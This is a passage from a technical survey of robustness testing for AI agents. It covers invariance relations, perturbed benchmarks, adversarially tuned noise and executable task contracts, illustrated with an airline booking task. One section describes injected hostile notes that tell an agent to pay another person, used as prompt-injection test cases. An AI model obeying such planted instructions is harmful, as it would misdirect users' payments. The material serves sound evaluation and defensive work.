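| Reservations, modified | R: `date` 12 June → 14 June; flight F12 → F14; `updated_at` → 09:05 | K: `departure_day` 12 June → 14 June; flight F12 → F14; `updated_at` → 11:42 |
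| Flights, modified | F12: free seats 4 → 5; F14: free seats 9 → 8 | F12: free seats 4 → 5; F14: free seats 9 → 8 |
| Payments, added | 5001: R, €30, 09:05 | 7310: K, €30, 11:41; 7311: K, €30, 11:42 |

Most of the differences between the two columns are harmless. The tester removes the timestamps, replaces the generated payment numbers with a neutral label such as "new payment", and maps K back to R and `departure_day` back to `date`. The reservation and flight changes are now identical, but the clean run has one new payment of €30 for R and the altered run has two. The agent charged the customer twice in the altered run, which violates the relation. Perhaps it looked for `date` after the update, didn't find it, and sent the update again.

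Let $\Delta$ and $\Delta'$ be the lists of changes from the clean and altered runs, *N* the step that removes timestamps and generated values, and *m* the renaming. Then ψ requires

$$N(\Delta) = m^{-1}\big(N(\Delta')\big)$$

The two sides must be multisets, which record how often each item occurs. Without their numbers and timestamps, the two payments are identical, so an ordinary set would merge them into one and the double charge would disappear from the comparison.

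Row order needs similar care, because two databases can store the same rows in different orders. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) sort the rows of each table before computing a fingerprint of its contents. They also warn against comparing logs of database commands, since two logs can differ even when the final rows are the same.

Liu and Lu took 71 recorded failures from AppWorld, a benchmark built on simulated apps for tasks such as messaging and playing music, and replayed each under two methods of controlling random numbers. In four cases, both methods reproduced the printed output and the oracle's verdict but left different rows in the phone app's tables, including different password-reset codes. An exact comparison of two agent runs would raise a false alarm over such codes. Ignoring the column containing them would hide a password reset that nobody asked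 the agent to make. Replacing each new code with a label such as "new code" prevents the false alarm while still showing that a reset happened.

The same caution applies to every field the tester ignores. Pysklo and colleagues list the ignored fields for each task and fail a run if it makes any other change that the task does not require.

The comparison program also needs its own test. Before running the experiments in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), the researchers damaged each type of database in known ways and confirmed that their comparison detected the damage. The airline's tester could delete another customer's reservation by hand and check that the program reports the deletion.

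### How relations mislead

Suppose two flights leave on 14 June at the same price. The agent books the morning flight in the clean run and the evening flight in the altered run. Both end states are correct, but the exact comparison reports a violation. The tester can add a preferred departure time to the request, so that only one flight fits. Alternatively, ψ can compare only what the request determines: the date, the amount and number of charges, and the absence of changes to other bookings. The tester can find such cases in advance by applying the comparison to several successful clean runs. If their end states differ, either the task has more than one correct result or the program did not remove some generated value.

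The snapshot can also miss other problems. The agent may have sent an email or asked a bank to reserve money on the customer's card, and these actions may not appear in the airline's tables. Liu and Lu found an example in AppWorld, where two replays of a recorded run had the same printed output, database changes and verdict. They then ran the same short program on both replays, which logged out and tried to add a playlist using an earlier login token. This worked in one replay but failed in the other, where the logout had cancelled the token. AppWorld kept its list of cancelled tokens in memory, so a database snapshot could not capture it.

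*VeriEvolve* (2026) lists similar gaps in other environments. In Notion, a workspace application, linked views can obscure the state the evaluator needs, and some browser tasks leave no observable result to check. Even a complete snapshot shows only the net effect of a run. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Approved Actions* that two writes can cancel each other out and leave no difference. An agent that moves the wrong customer's reservation and then moves it back may pass the comparison, even though the customer could have received two alarming emails. Detecting this requires a log of events as well as the snapshots.

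Two runs can also be wrong in the same way. If the agent leaves R on 12 June both times, the end states agree and the invariance relation holds. Cho and colleagues measured how often this happens on language tasks with known correct answers. They ran about 561,000 tests with 36 relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The source answer was wrong in about 37 percent of the tests, and the relation still held in nearly three quarters of those (about 27 percent of all tests). A satisfied relation is therefore weak evidence that an agent is correct, and the tester should at least check that the clean run did what the customer asked.

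The opposite error, a violation without a fault, is also common. Across all the tests, 18 percent violated a relation. The researchers inspected more than 900 of these violations by hand and judged 62 percent to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a transformation that changed the text too much or too little. In one case, a relation meant to introduce a harmless misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul". Comparing end states does not prevent this sort of error, and neither does repeating the test. Of the false alarms from faulty transformations, 46 percent recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21 percent of the real faults. Repetition is still necessary because an agent can violate a relation by chance.

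A relation may also depend on unstated conditions. Moving all dates by a week should move the booking by a week, but only if the new flights have free seats, the fares are the same and the customer is still within the deadline for changes. The relation about the more expensive flight holds only if the search tool still shows the cheapest one. If the tool returns only ten flights and the new record pushes the cheapest off the list, the agent no longer has the same information.

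Such conditions are safest in the test program. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes a tool that lets testers attach explicit restrictions to a relation and marks any group of runs that does not meet them as invalid. The paper reports false-alarm rates from 0 to 70 percent, depending on the relation and the task, so a tester should inspect a sample of violations for each relation.

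### An experiment with coding agents

Drăgoi tested invariance on agents that change a real environment, a repository of Java code. The transformation program renamed about 900 classes, methods and variables per task. It saved each new name in a map and applied the same map to the project's tests, and a language model then updated the names in the task description. This is the same bookkeeping as changing R to K, on a much larger scale. The program skipped names that outside software depends on, such as those of classes linked to database tables, because renaming them could break the code, and then the relation would not hold.

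A second version of each task also changed the control flow, for example by replacing one type of loop with another, and a third shuffled the order of the methods as well. Drăgoi ran Claude Code on 25 tasks and Codex on 24, repeating each original and altered version ten times, and measured the share of the project's tests that passed.

On average, Claude Code scored 1.6 to 2.6 points higher on the altered versions than on the originals. Codex's changes ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 1.3. None of these differences was statistically significant in a paired comparison of the averages. They were also smaller than the typical variation between runs of the same task, which had a standard deviation of 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex. A separate test confirmed that the effect was within 2.5 points on 19 of Claude Code's 25 tasks and 13 of Codex's 24, and was inconclusive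 on the rest.

Earlier experiments had found larger losses for language models working without tools. In one study of program repair that Drăgoi cites, similar changes reduced success by 4.1 to 16.0 percent. Drăgoi attributes the difference to an agent's ability to read the altered code, run it and correct its mistakes. This is plausible, but the agents also used newer models, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of tools from that of a better model. The renaming also covered only the files involved in the known solution and others closely connected to them, so the agents could still read familiar code elsewhere.

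The result supports only the claim that ordinary renaming and restructuring did not noticeably harm these two agents on tasks from two repositories. It provides little evidence about harder changes, since the new names were sensible alternatives rather than misleading ones. It also covers success rates rather than full end states, and two versions of the code can pass the same tests but behave differently in a case the tests do not cover.

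### Relations for tasks that already have an oracle

Drăgoi's tasks came with an oracle, the project's tests, and most benchmark tasks also have one. If an oracle compares the complete end state with the only correct one, an invariance relation adds nothing, because two runs that both match that state must also match each other.

Few oracles are that complete. In the four AppWorld cases with different phone tables, the oracle gave the same verdict because it checked only what the task required. Comparing the tables can reveal an unwanted change that nobody thought to forbid. Relations are also useful for requests that have no oracle, such as real customer messages replayed in a copy of the airline's system. A tester can check whether rewording a message changes the result without first working out the correct end state.

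A relation can also produce the oracle for an altered task. If the original goal state has R on 14 June, moving every date in that state a week later gives the goal state for the shifted task. This takes less work and is less error-prone than writing a new goal state by hand, as long as the conditions for the shift hold.

Relations can also expose faults in the oracle itself. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) reports a benchmark whose grading program reset the database, ran the reference solution to obtain the correct state, and then did not restore the state the agent had left. Two simple relations detect this fault without a human, a model call or a second grader. Scoring the same run twice must give the same verdict, and the database must not change after the session ends. Suppose the airline's grader had the same fault and the agent had left reservation R on 12 June. The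 first scoring would correctly fail the run, but the second would pass it because the grader had moved R to 14 June.

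## Building perturbed versions of existing benchmarks

A tester rarely has to write the tasks for a robustness test from scratch, because an existing benchmark already has requests, starting states, tools and an oracle. The tester has to alter a task without breaking these parts. The first two entries on the airline's test list, a reworded request and renamed fields in the reservation reader's responses, show how to do this.

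### From a clean task to a matched pair

The base benchmark needs an oracle that checks the end state, because an edit may lead the agent to take a different but sensible route. Tasks that the agent never solves are of little use, since their scores can't fall. The tester should use earlier runs to identify and drop these tasks, not the clean runs used in the comparison. Otherwise the set will favour tasks where the agent was lucky on the clean run, and scores will drop on the next attempt even without an edit.

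The tester then edits only one component, so that any change in the result must come from that edit or from chance. A component can span several tools. If the reservation reader starts calling the date `departure_day` while the update tool still expects `date`, the agent has to handle a mismatch between the tools as well as a new name. A real API release would probably rename both, so the tester should treat the field names as one component and change them everywhere the agent sees them.

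A program can rename the fields using a saved map from old names to new ones. Rewording the customer's message takes a language model or a person, because simple rules produce few natural paraphrases.

The tester may also need to adapt the oracle. Changing names in the tool responses does not change the database, so the goal state still applies. If the tester also renames the database columns, the comparison program must map the new names back to the originals. Deleting "14 June" from the customer's message also leaves the goal state unchanged, but the simulated customer must then know the date. Separate checks must confirm that each altered task still has the same answer and that the agent can still reach it.

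The tester runs the same agent on both versions, with the same harness and time limit, and subtracts the results task by task. Tasks differ widely in difficulty, and this pairing keeps the difference out of the comparison. A short record lets someone else repeat the test:

| Item | Renamed fields | Reworded request |
|---|---|---|
| Base task | Move reservation R, airline set 1.3 | Move reservation R, airline set 1.3 |
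| Component | Field names in tool responses and arguments | Customer's first message |
| Source of the edit | Renaming program, version 2 | Model name, model version and full prompt |
| How to reproduce it | Seed 4107 | Stored text of the new message |
| Goal state | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The tester can reproduce the renaming from its seed alone, because the program always produces the same names from the same seed. But the tester has to keep the reworded text itself, since the provider may change or withdraw the model that produced it.

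### AgentPerturb: twelve edits per task

In AgentPerturb, Xu and colleagues use language models for most of this work. Each edit changes one of four targets in one of three ways. A missing edit removes information that the task needs, a redundant edit adds irrelevant information, and an incorrect edit replaces something valid with something wrong. Applied to the airline task, the 12 combinations might look like this:

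| Target | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | Leaves out "14 June" | Adds a long story about an earlier trip | Misspells the name of the destination |
| Written procedures | Leaves out the step that reads the reservation | Adds the baggage policy | Names a booking tool that doesn't exist |
| Carried-over context | Drops the reservation number given earlier | Adds an old conversation about a refund | Links R to the wrong passenger |
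| Tool descriptions | Hides the update tool's date argument | Adds a second, fake search tool | Claims that the update tool handles only business class |

To perturb a task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro first reads the clean version and selects a target and type of edit that suit it. Next, a model writes the edit, guided by examples and a list of permitted tricks. It is instructed to preserve the meaning of every number, date and name, and to avoid words such as "fake" or "benchmark" that would give the edit away. For "missing" edits, which remove a fact, the researchers then add a note that allows the user simulator to supply the fact if the agent asks. Finally, a model that did not write the edit checks that only the intended target changed, that the goal is the same, and that the task still runs and can be solved. The program regenerates any edit that fails a check.

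Only the redundant edits strictly preserve the task's meaning. The "missing" edits remove a fact and the "incorrect" edits introduce a false one, so although the goal stays the same, the agent has to ask, look elsewhere or notice a conflict. AgentPerturb's overall performance loss therefore reflects both agents being distracted by clutter and agents failing to check information.

One of its cases shows a failure to check. The agent had to work out how much value an acquisition would add, using the formula

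$$(\text{acquirer's multiple} - \text{purchase multiple}) \times \text{target's earnings} = (17.1 - 4.5) \times 466 = 5{,}871.6$$

in millions of dollars. The edit deleted the 17.1 from a plan in the earlier conversation, although the figure still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings, multiplied them by 4.5 and reported 2,097.0. It neither reread the deck nor asked the user.

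Two features of the construction make the results harder to interpret. The instructions for incorrect edits forbid substituting a different value, yet one of the paper's illustrations changes the branch named in a coding request from "main" to "release". Unless something else in the task reveals the right branch, this edit creates a different task. APEX-Agents also has no earlier conversation to edit, so the model generates one and then alters it. The perturbed task therefore contains a conversation that the original lacks, and a proper control would include the generated conversation without the alteration. The procedures may have the same problem, since the generator appends its altered plan to the instruction.

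### What ten models lost

Xu and colleagues ran every model in the same harness, Codex CLI. The table shows each model's clean and perturbed scores, and the drop between them as a share of the clean score.

| Model | APEX-Agents | Loss | Toolathlon | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
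| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 → 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6% |
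| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 → 18.7 | 22.1% |

The average score fell by 21.8 percent on APEX-Agents and 26.4 percent on Toolathlon. The average of the ten models' individual percentage losses is almost the same for APEX-Agents but 29.9 percent for Toolathlon, because the weakest models there lost the largest shares of their scores. The models' rankings by loss on the two benchmarks are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.05, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

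Among the five models with complete results for every combination of target and edit type, the most damaging edits also differed between the two benchmarks. On APEX-Agents, the most harmful target was the written procedures and the most harmful edit type was redundant information, but several combinations did similar damage. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's message did far more damage than any other combination. Agents may need to ask the user for the missing information, so much of the Toolathlon loss may come from agents that don't ask.

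Perturbation can also make successful runs more expensive, which success rates don't measure. Successful runs by Hunyuan-3-High, the only model whose costs the paper analyses, used 73 percent more tokens on average under perturbation, and successes per million tokens fell by 44 percent. The median successful run cost almost the same as before. A few runs that looped raised the average, so an airline that budgeted from the median run would underestimate its bill.

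### What 25 tasks can resolve

Each model ran each task once without an edit and once with each of the 12 edits. Each perturbed score is therefore based on 300 runs from only 25 tasks, and the clean score it is compared with is based on 25 runs, one per task.

These results are enough to show that the edits lower scores. All ten models scored lower on both benchmarks, which would rarely happen by chance, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's drop from 88.0 to 47.0 is far too large for a few lucky clean runs to explain.

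A sample of 25 runs is too small to rank models with similar losses. Toolathlon scores each run as a pass or a fail, so one clean run is worth 4 points. GLM-5.2 passed four clean tasks and Qwen3.8-Max passed three. Their perturbed scores are identical, so the gap between their losses, 55.6 and 40.8 percent respectively, comes from one clean run. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for four passes in 25 runs is 6 to 35 percent. The paper also doesn't explain GPT-5.6-Sol's clean score of 34.0, a percentage that no number of passes in 25 or fewer single runs can produce.

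The evidence for the finer comparisons is even weaker. Xu and colleagues found that a false tool description lowered Hunyuan-3-High's success rate by 21.1 points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3. Each figure comes from only 19 edits, so the drops represent net losses of four successes and one success. Their explanation is plausible, since a false description causes no error message that might alert the agent, but these results alone would not establish it.

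The 25 Toolathlon tasks are the ones for which the clean run and all 12 perturbed runs finished within the compute budget. If perturbations send some agents into long loops, this rule may have removed the tasks where the perturbations did the most harm.

The researchers also read 30 failures by DeepSeek-V4-Flash on tasks that it had passed without the edit. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and it did not suspect in any of the 30 that its input had been altered. The researchers ran each task only once with the edit and once without it, so some of these failures would have happened anyway. According to the paper, these 30 are all such cases, but the drop in the model's score on APEX-Agents suggests far more than the ten listed for that benchmark.

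### Three other designs

Other benchmarks differ in what they edit and how. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) applies fixed rules to short tasks that need a single tool call. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to corrupt messages while the agent works. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) runs web agents on two versions of the same website.

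| Benchmark | Base tasks | What changes | Source of the edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPerturb | 25 tasks from each of two public benchmarks | Request, procedures, context, tool descriptions | Language model, before the run |
| ToolRobustBench | 48 new tasks with local tools | Tool names and descriptions, request, tool response, error report | Fixed rules |
| AgentNoiseBench | Samples from τ²-bench, VitaBench and two sets of research questions | User's messages, tool responses | Language model, during the run |
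| SkillShift-Bench | 355 new tasks on three websites | Software version or theme, page code and appearance, a pop-up | Real releases and seeded programs |

### Rules, and the stage where a call goes wrong

Edits made by fixed rules have less natural variety, but researchers know exactly what changed. ToolRobustBench uses a program to apply 14 kinds of edit at three strengths. The researchers used a language model only to vary the wording of request templates before they finalized them. The tools run locally and always return the same result for the same arguments, so answers can be scored without a model.

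The total of 15,456 instances counts model outputs rather than different tasks. Seven models each answered 48 base tasks under 42 edited conditions, plus four sets of clean runs:

$$7 \times \big[(4 \times 48) + (14 \times 3 \times 48)\big] = 15{,}456$$

There are 2,016 distinct edited instances behind this number, all derived from the same 48 tasks.

The exact answers let the scorer find the agent's first mistake. It checks in order whether the agent selected the right tool, understood the tool's format, filled in the right arguments and interpreted the response correctly. Suppose the airline's tools have similar names, and the agent calls a hotel tool with a hotel's booking number. The call contains a wrong argument, but the scorer attributes the failure to the choice of tool, which it checks first.

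Two small trials with GPT-5.4-mini support this kind of tracing. In the first, edited tool names had caused the model to choose the wrong tool, and adding plain names beside them raised its successes from 21 to 30 out of 30. In the second, the requests had been edited, and the scorer had traced many apparent argument errors to the choice of tool. Extra instructions about arguments left the score at 21 out of 30. A tester who saw only the final errors might have tried those instructions first.

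Average success was 97.9 percent on clean tasks, 91.8 percent with edited tool names and descriptions, 77.3 percent with edited requests, 68.8 percent with execution faults and 45.5 percent with damaged tool responses. The hardest edit, which removes evidence from the tool response, left only 14.2 percent success. However, at the strongest setting, a human reviewer could recover at least part of the answer from the damaged response in only 7 of 20 cases, compared with all 20 at the weakest. Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that the tasks are not systematically unrecoverable holds for the weaker edits, but at full strength much of the loss may come from missing answers rather than poor handling of evidence.

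The design is also narrower than AgentPerturb's. Each task needs one tool call, so it can show which stage of a call is fragile, but not whether an agent would discover the mistake ten steps later.

### Combining two edits

Results are easier to interpret when a test makes only one edit, but deployed agents can meet several problems at once. ToolRobustBench tests five pairs of edits at medium and heavy strength. In one pair, a request with conflicting instructions is followed by a response with competing answers. At medium strength, average success was 44.8 percent on the pairs and 62.1 percent on the harder edit of each pair alone. At heavy strength, it was 20.0 percent on the pairs and 29.2 percent on the harder edit alone.

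Zheng and colleagues take the gap as a sign that edits interact. But two unrelated obstacles will also stop an agent more often than the worse one alone. If two edits cause failures independently and nearly all clean runs succeed, the expected success rate is roughly the product of the separate rates:

$$s_{ab} \approx s_a \times s_b$$

The paper's averages imply about 0.62 × 0.89 = 0.55 at medium strength and 0.29 × 0.72 = 0.21 at heavy strength. The observed values were 0.45 and 0.20, which suggests some extra damage at medium strength and almost none at heavy strength. This calculation is rough because it multiplies averages and each model had just 16 instances of each pair at each strength.

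A tester who combines two edits needs results from four conditions: the clean task, each edit alone, and both together. Entry 9 on the airline's list combines a timeout with a failed read. Without separate results for each, a tester can't tell whether the combination creates a new problem or just gives the agent two chances to fail.

### Edits made during the run

A tester can inspect a static edit, such as a rewritten tool description, before any agent sees it. Other edits have to be made during the run, because the text they change depends on what the agent does. AgentNoiseBench makes such edits with a language model, which rewrites user messages and tool responses before they reach the agent.

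Wang and colleagues adjusted the rewriting model's instructions to do as much harm as possible to a strong reference agent, on the condition that the task stayed solvable:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{deg}}\big(A_{\text{ref}},\ G(x;\theta)\big) \quad \text{subject to } G(x;\theta) \text{ being solvable}$$

Here *x* is the original message, θ the instructions, *G* the rewritten message, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{deg}}$ the fall in the reference agent's performance. They then fixed the instructions and tested 24 models four times per task. Average accuracy fell by 20.8 percent. This shouldn't be compared with AgentPerturb's similar figure of 21.8 percent on APEX-Agents, because only the 20.8 percent comes from a search for harmful edits. It therefore measures the drop under deliberately difficult noise, not under the noise in ordinary messages.

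The search may not have worked as intended, though. Wang and colleagues name o3 as an example of the reference agent, and o3 lost a smaller share of its τ²-bench score than any other model under both user noise and tool noise.

Even with fixed instructions, two agents can also face different conditions, because agents that make different calls receive different responses and the model rewrites each response afresh. A tester can reduce the problem by storing every rewritten message and reusing it when another agent makes the same call. One clear advantage of run-time edits is that the tester can choose when they occur. For most models tested, noise in the middle of a run did more harm than noise at the start or end.

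One of the benchmark's airline examples shows why it is hard to keep tasks solvable. A customer asks how many suitcases her reservation allows. The correct tool response lists an economy ticket and one bag, while the altered one lists first class and three bags, with no sign of an error. The agent can find the truth only if another source shows it, and Wang and colleagues don't report how often their edits made a task unsolvable. In their tests, tool noise did more harm than user noise. On τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 fell from 0.56 to 0.30 with tool noise and to 0.50 with user noise. Some of that difference may come from tasks that the noise made impossible.

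The detailed results also contain discrepancies. GPT-4.1's clean score on the delivery tasks is 38.0 in the user-noise results but 48.6 in the tool-noise results, although clean runs contain no noise of either kind. One kind of user noise consists of questions that test the limits of the policy. On the airline tasks, all 16 models listed under it have the same scores as in their clean runs, down to the decimal, which would be very unlikely if the runs were independent. The clean airline scores are also consistent with 12 tasks run four times each, which would make them too coarse to show small differences.

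### Real version changes

SkillShift-Bench takes some of its changes from real software. Chen and colleagues built tasks for GitLab (software development), Magento (online shops) and WordPress (publishing). They paired GitLab 12.0 with 16.0, Magento 1.9 with 2.4, and one WordPress theme with another, and kept the projects, products and posts the same within each pair.

They then crossed this change with two artificial ones. A seeded program alters the appearance and underlying code of each page, or a pop-up blocks the page until the agent closes it. The researchers checked by hand that every task had a solution in all six conditions, and revised or dropped those that didn't. The success rates for ASI, one of four methods tested, show the design:

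| Website | No further change | Altered page code and appearance | Pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version or theme | 53.7% | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| Changed version or theme | 41.8% | 33.2% | 15.8% |

The pop-up hurts performance by far the most, even though it doesn't reappear after the agent closes it. In Magento, ASI with GPT-5 mini failed 29 tasks with the pop-up that it had solved without it, running out of steps on 26 of them.

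The 12-point drop from the first row to the second is the effect of a real upgrade, but the menus, forms and page addresses all changed together, so the drop cannot be attributed to any one of them. The two GitLab versions are also about four years apart, and an operator who upgrades regularly would face smaller changes each time. The columns isolate narrower causes but use artificial changes.

Chen and colleagues designed the benchmark to test whether web agents can reuse skills, or procedures learned on the original site. ASI called a learned skill only about 0.16 times per task. Much of its drop in performance must therefore come from its ordinary clicks and typing, so the results are better evidence about web agents in general than about learned skills.

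### Public tasks and fresh ones

Public benchmarks let researchers compare results, but a model may have seen the tasks or their solutions in training. Editing a familiar task can then lower the score because the model no longer recognises it, even if the same edit would not lower the score on a new task. Once the edited versions are published, later models may be trained on them too.

Generated tasks avoid this if the tester keeps the seed private. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) generates timetables with gaps that the agent has to fill, choosing from 25 candidates for each gap. Some candidates are decoys that fit the gap but break a limit on the whole timetable, such as its total price. The generator accepts a decoy only if it can't be part of a valid solution, so each puzzle has exactly one answer. Adding decoys lowered the scores of all three model sizes tested. A tester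 could use the same method to make pairs of tasks that have the same timetable and answer but different numbers of decoys.

Such sets also take little time to run. Yang and colleagues use stored files to answer every tool call, whereas in the τ²-bench logs they examined, the environment and its simulated user took about 41 percent of the evaluation time. But success on a timetable puzzle is weak evidence about how well an airline agent would perform, because the puzzle has no customer, policy or payment.

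The airline can instead generate new passengers, flights and fares for the kinds of task it already has, and compute each goal state from those records. Running the public and new tasks unedited is a first check on whether the agent is already familiar with the public ones. If it does much worse on new tasks of similar difficulty, some of its drop in performance on edited public tasks may also come from not recognizing them.

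## Checking that a changed task is the same task and can still be solved

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80 percent of clean tasks, and fair edits don't change its success rate. If the edits make 10 percent of the tasks impossible, its score falls to 72 percent, and a tester who doesn't check whether the tasks can still be solved will report an eight-point loss of robustness. In general, if a share *q* of the altered tasks is invalid and the agent fails all of them, a clean success rate *s* appears to fall by *q* × *s* even if the agent is perfectly robust to fair edits. Automatic searches for failures are especially prone to this error, because an agent fails an impossible task every time.

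### Five checks in order

The tester can check each altered task before running any agent on it. The quickest checks come first, so that the tester finds broken files before spending time on whether the task can be solved.

1. The task is well-formed. It loads, and every record and tool definition has its required fields.
2. The edit is permitted. The tester lists in advance what may change, and a program confirms that everything else matches the original.
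3. It is the same task, with the same defining facts and the same correct outcome.
4. It can still be solved by at least one course of action that the rules allow.
5. The oracle is still right. It passes a correct run on the altered task and fails an incorrect one.

Testers need to choose the permitted edits carefully, because an editable field in a benchmark may still define the task. In AgentDojo, a security benchmark for agents, one editable field in the Slack tasks also identifies a channel, so changing it produces a well-formed task about a different channel.

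### Executable task contracts

Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as the Same Task?*, turn the first four checks into a program that they call an executable task contract. For each task, the tester writes down the protected facts $P_C$, the protected relations between records $R_C$, and the authorised outcome $Q_C$. For the airline request, these might be:

- Facts: R is on 12 June, the customer wants 14 June, and the fare difference is €30.
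- Relations: R and the payment card both belong to this customer.
- Outcome: R is on 14 June, with one charge of €30 and no other change.

Let *z* be the original task instance and *z′* the altered one. They are the same task if all three items match:

$$\text{SameTask}_C(z,z') \iff P_C(z')=P_C(z)\ \wedge\ R_C(z')=R_C(z)\ \wedge\ Q_C(z')\equiv Q_C(z)$$

The last condition means that both versions accept the same outcomes. The contract also defines a set of accepted plans, $\Pi_C$. The altered task is feasible if at least one of them, carried out in the altered environment, reaches the original outcome:

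$$F_C(z,z') \iff \exists\,\pi\in\Pi_C:\ \text{Exec}(z',\pi)\ \text{satisfies}\ Q_C(z)$$

With *K* for well-formed and $L_C$ for permitted, the full rule is

$$\text{Valid}_C(z\to z') = K \wedge L_C \wedge \text{SameTask}_C \wedge F_C$$

Suppose the airline's contract allows changes to field names and to which booking tools are available, and accepts plans that use either the main update tool or the backup.

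| Change | Well-formed | Permitted | Same task | Solvable | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The date field has a new name everywhere | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The customer asks for 15 June | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| The main update tool is down, the backup works | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Both tools are down | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

The request for 15 June counts as solvable because the agent could still move R to 14 June, although the customer no longer wants that. A tester who checked only solvability would therefore keep this edit even though it changes the task.

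Disabling the main tool is a valid change only because the contract accepts the backup. Shahriyar and colleagues measured the effect of such choices by judging 192 versions of 16 small tasks under three contracts. A contract that accepted only the main route allowed 64 versions, and one that also accepted the backup allowed 80. A third contract left out the recipient and allowed 128, including 48 in which the edit had changed or added a recipient. A program can enforce a contract exactly, but it can't detect that the contract leaves out an important fact.

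### What simpler rules let through

Many evaluations accept any well-formed edit, or any edit that keeps the text close to the original. To compare these rules with contracts, the researchers built 64 test tasks in email, payments, calendars and access control, each in 28 versions. Some versions added a harmless note to a record. Others added a hostile note that told the agent to do something else, such as pay another person. A hostile note doesn't change the correct payee, so it is a valid test. A few versions replaced the payee or another defining fact, which made them different tasks.

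Four open models ran every version under two prompts, for a total of 14,336 runs. The researchers scored the same stored runs under each rule, so any difference in scores came from which versions the rule counted.

The closeness rule accepted an edit if the distance between embeddings was within a threshold, set so that 95 percent of harmless edits on separate tasks passed. Across four embedding models, the thresholds allowed 75 to 100 percent of the edits that changed the task, yet rejected 24 to 45 percent of the valid hostile notes. Adding a sentence can move a record's embedding further than replacing one name, so a customer's long story about an earlier trip could count as a bigger change than replacing 14 June with 15 June.

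A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. One that was tested rejected all 640 valid notes but still allowed 32 of the 128 task-changing edits. The researchers also prove that a threshold can protect a fact only if no chain of small allowed steps leads to a text where the fact is different. Ordinary embeddings don't guarantee this for a date or a payee.

The choice of rule changed the results for some models. Under one threshold, attacks appeared to succeed against Mistral-7B on all 64 tasks. On 38 of them, every counted success came from a version with a changed fact, which leaves 26. The threshold had also rejected 367 of the 640 valid notes, and under the contract alone the count was 48. For two other models, the count was 64 under all three rules, so a tester who looked only at those models would not have noticed that the choice of rule mattered.

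The researchers deliberately made edits that changed the task, and they tested only small models on highly structured tasks. The experiment shows that closeness to the original is a poor substitute for checking the facts, but it does not show how often ordinary paraphrases change a task.

### Evidence that a task can be solved

The usual test of solvability is to replay a saved solution. Shahriyar and colleagues evaluated this test on 16 small tasks, each with a main route and an approved backup. They made six versions of each task and searched every possible course of action to find which versions could be solved.

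| Version | Saved solution works | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Harmless note | 16 | 16 |
| Main route disabled | 0 | 16 |
| Main route renamed | 0 | 16 |
| Both routes disabled | 0 | 0 |
| Extra recipient also accepted | 16 | 0 |

The saved solution failed on 32 of the 96 versions although the task could still be done, and worked on 16 that had become a different task. A successful replay therefore proves that a solution exists, but a failed one shows only that the saved solution no longer works. Replay also can't reveal a mistake that the saved solution shares with the answer key. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of benchmarks in which agents apply written policies, traced errors of this kind. If the airline's tester misread the rule on fare differences when writing both the solution and the goal state, the replay would still succeed.

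Exhaustive search is the only one of these methods that can prove a task impossible. For the airline, a small model could record R's date, the number of charges and which tools are working, and a program could then try every sequence of calls up to a fixed length. The proof holds only for the model, so if the real airline also lets the agent hand the customer to a colleague and the model omits that option, the search may reject a solvable task.

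A tester can instead write an adapted reference solution, such as one that uses the backup tool. This works well when an edit changes the route to the solution, but the tester knows things the agent doesn't. If an edit deletes "14 June" from the request and the agent has nobody to ask, a script that books 14 June will still pass, although no agent could know the date. The adapted solution should therefore use only facts the agent can obtain.

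Running a strong agent avoids this problem, because it starts with the same information as the agents under test. One legitimate success shows that the task is solvable, but repeated failure is much weaker evidence that it is unsolvable. If the strong agent succeeds with probability *p* on each run, the chance that all eight runs fail is $(1-p)^8$. When it solves a task 5 percent of the time, this chance is 66 percent, so the tester would discard most such tasks as unsolvable. The remaining set contains too few hard tasks and favours models that resemble the strong agent.

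A human trial can show that some tasks that would otherwise be discarded are solvable. For *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a customer-service benchmark with emotional users, a person using the tools completed selected tasks that every tested model had failed in every trial. Human trials are slow, so it makes sense to reserve them for tasks that no model solves.

### Three acceptance tests for changed environments

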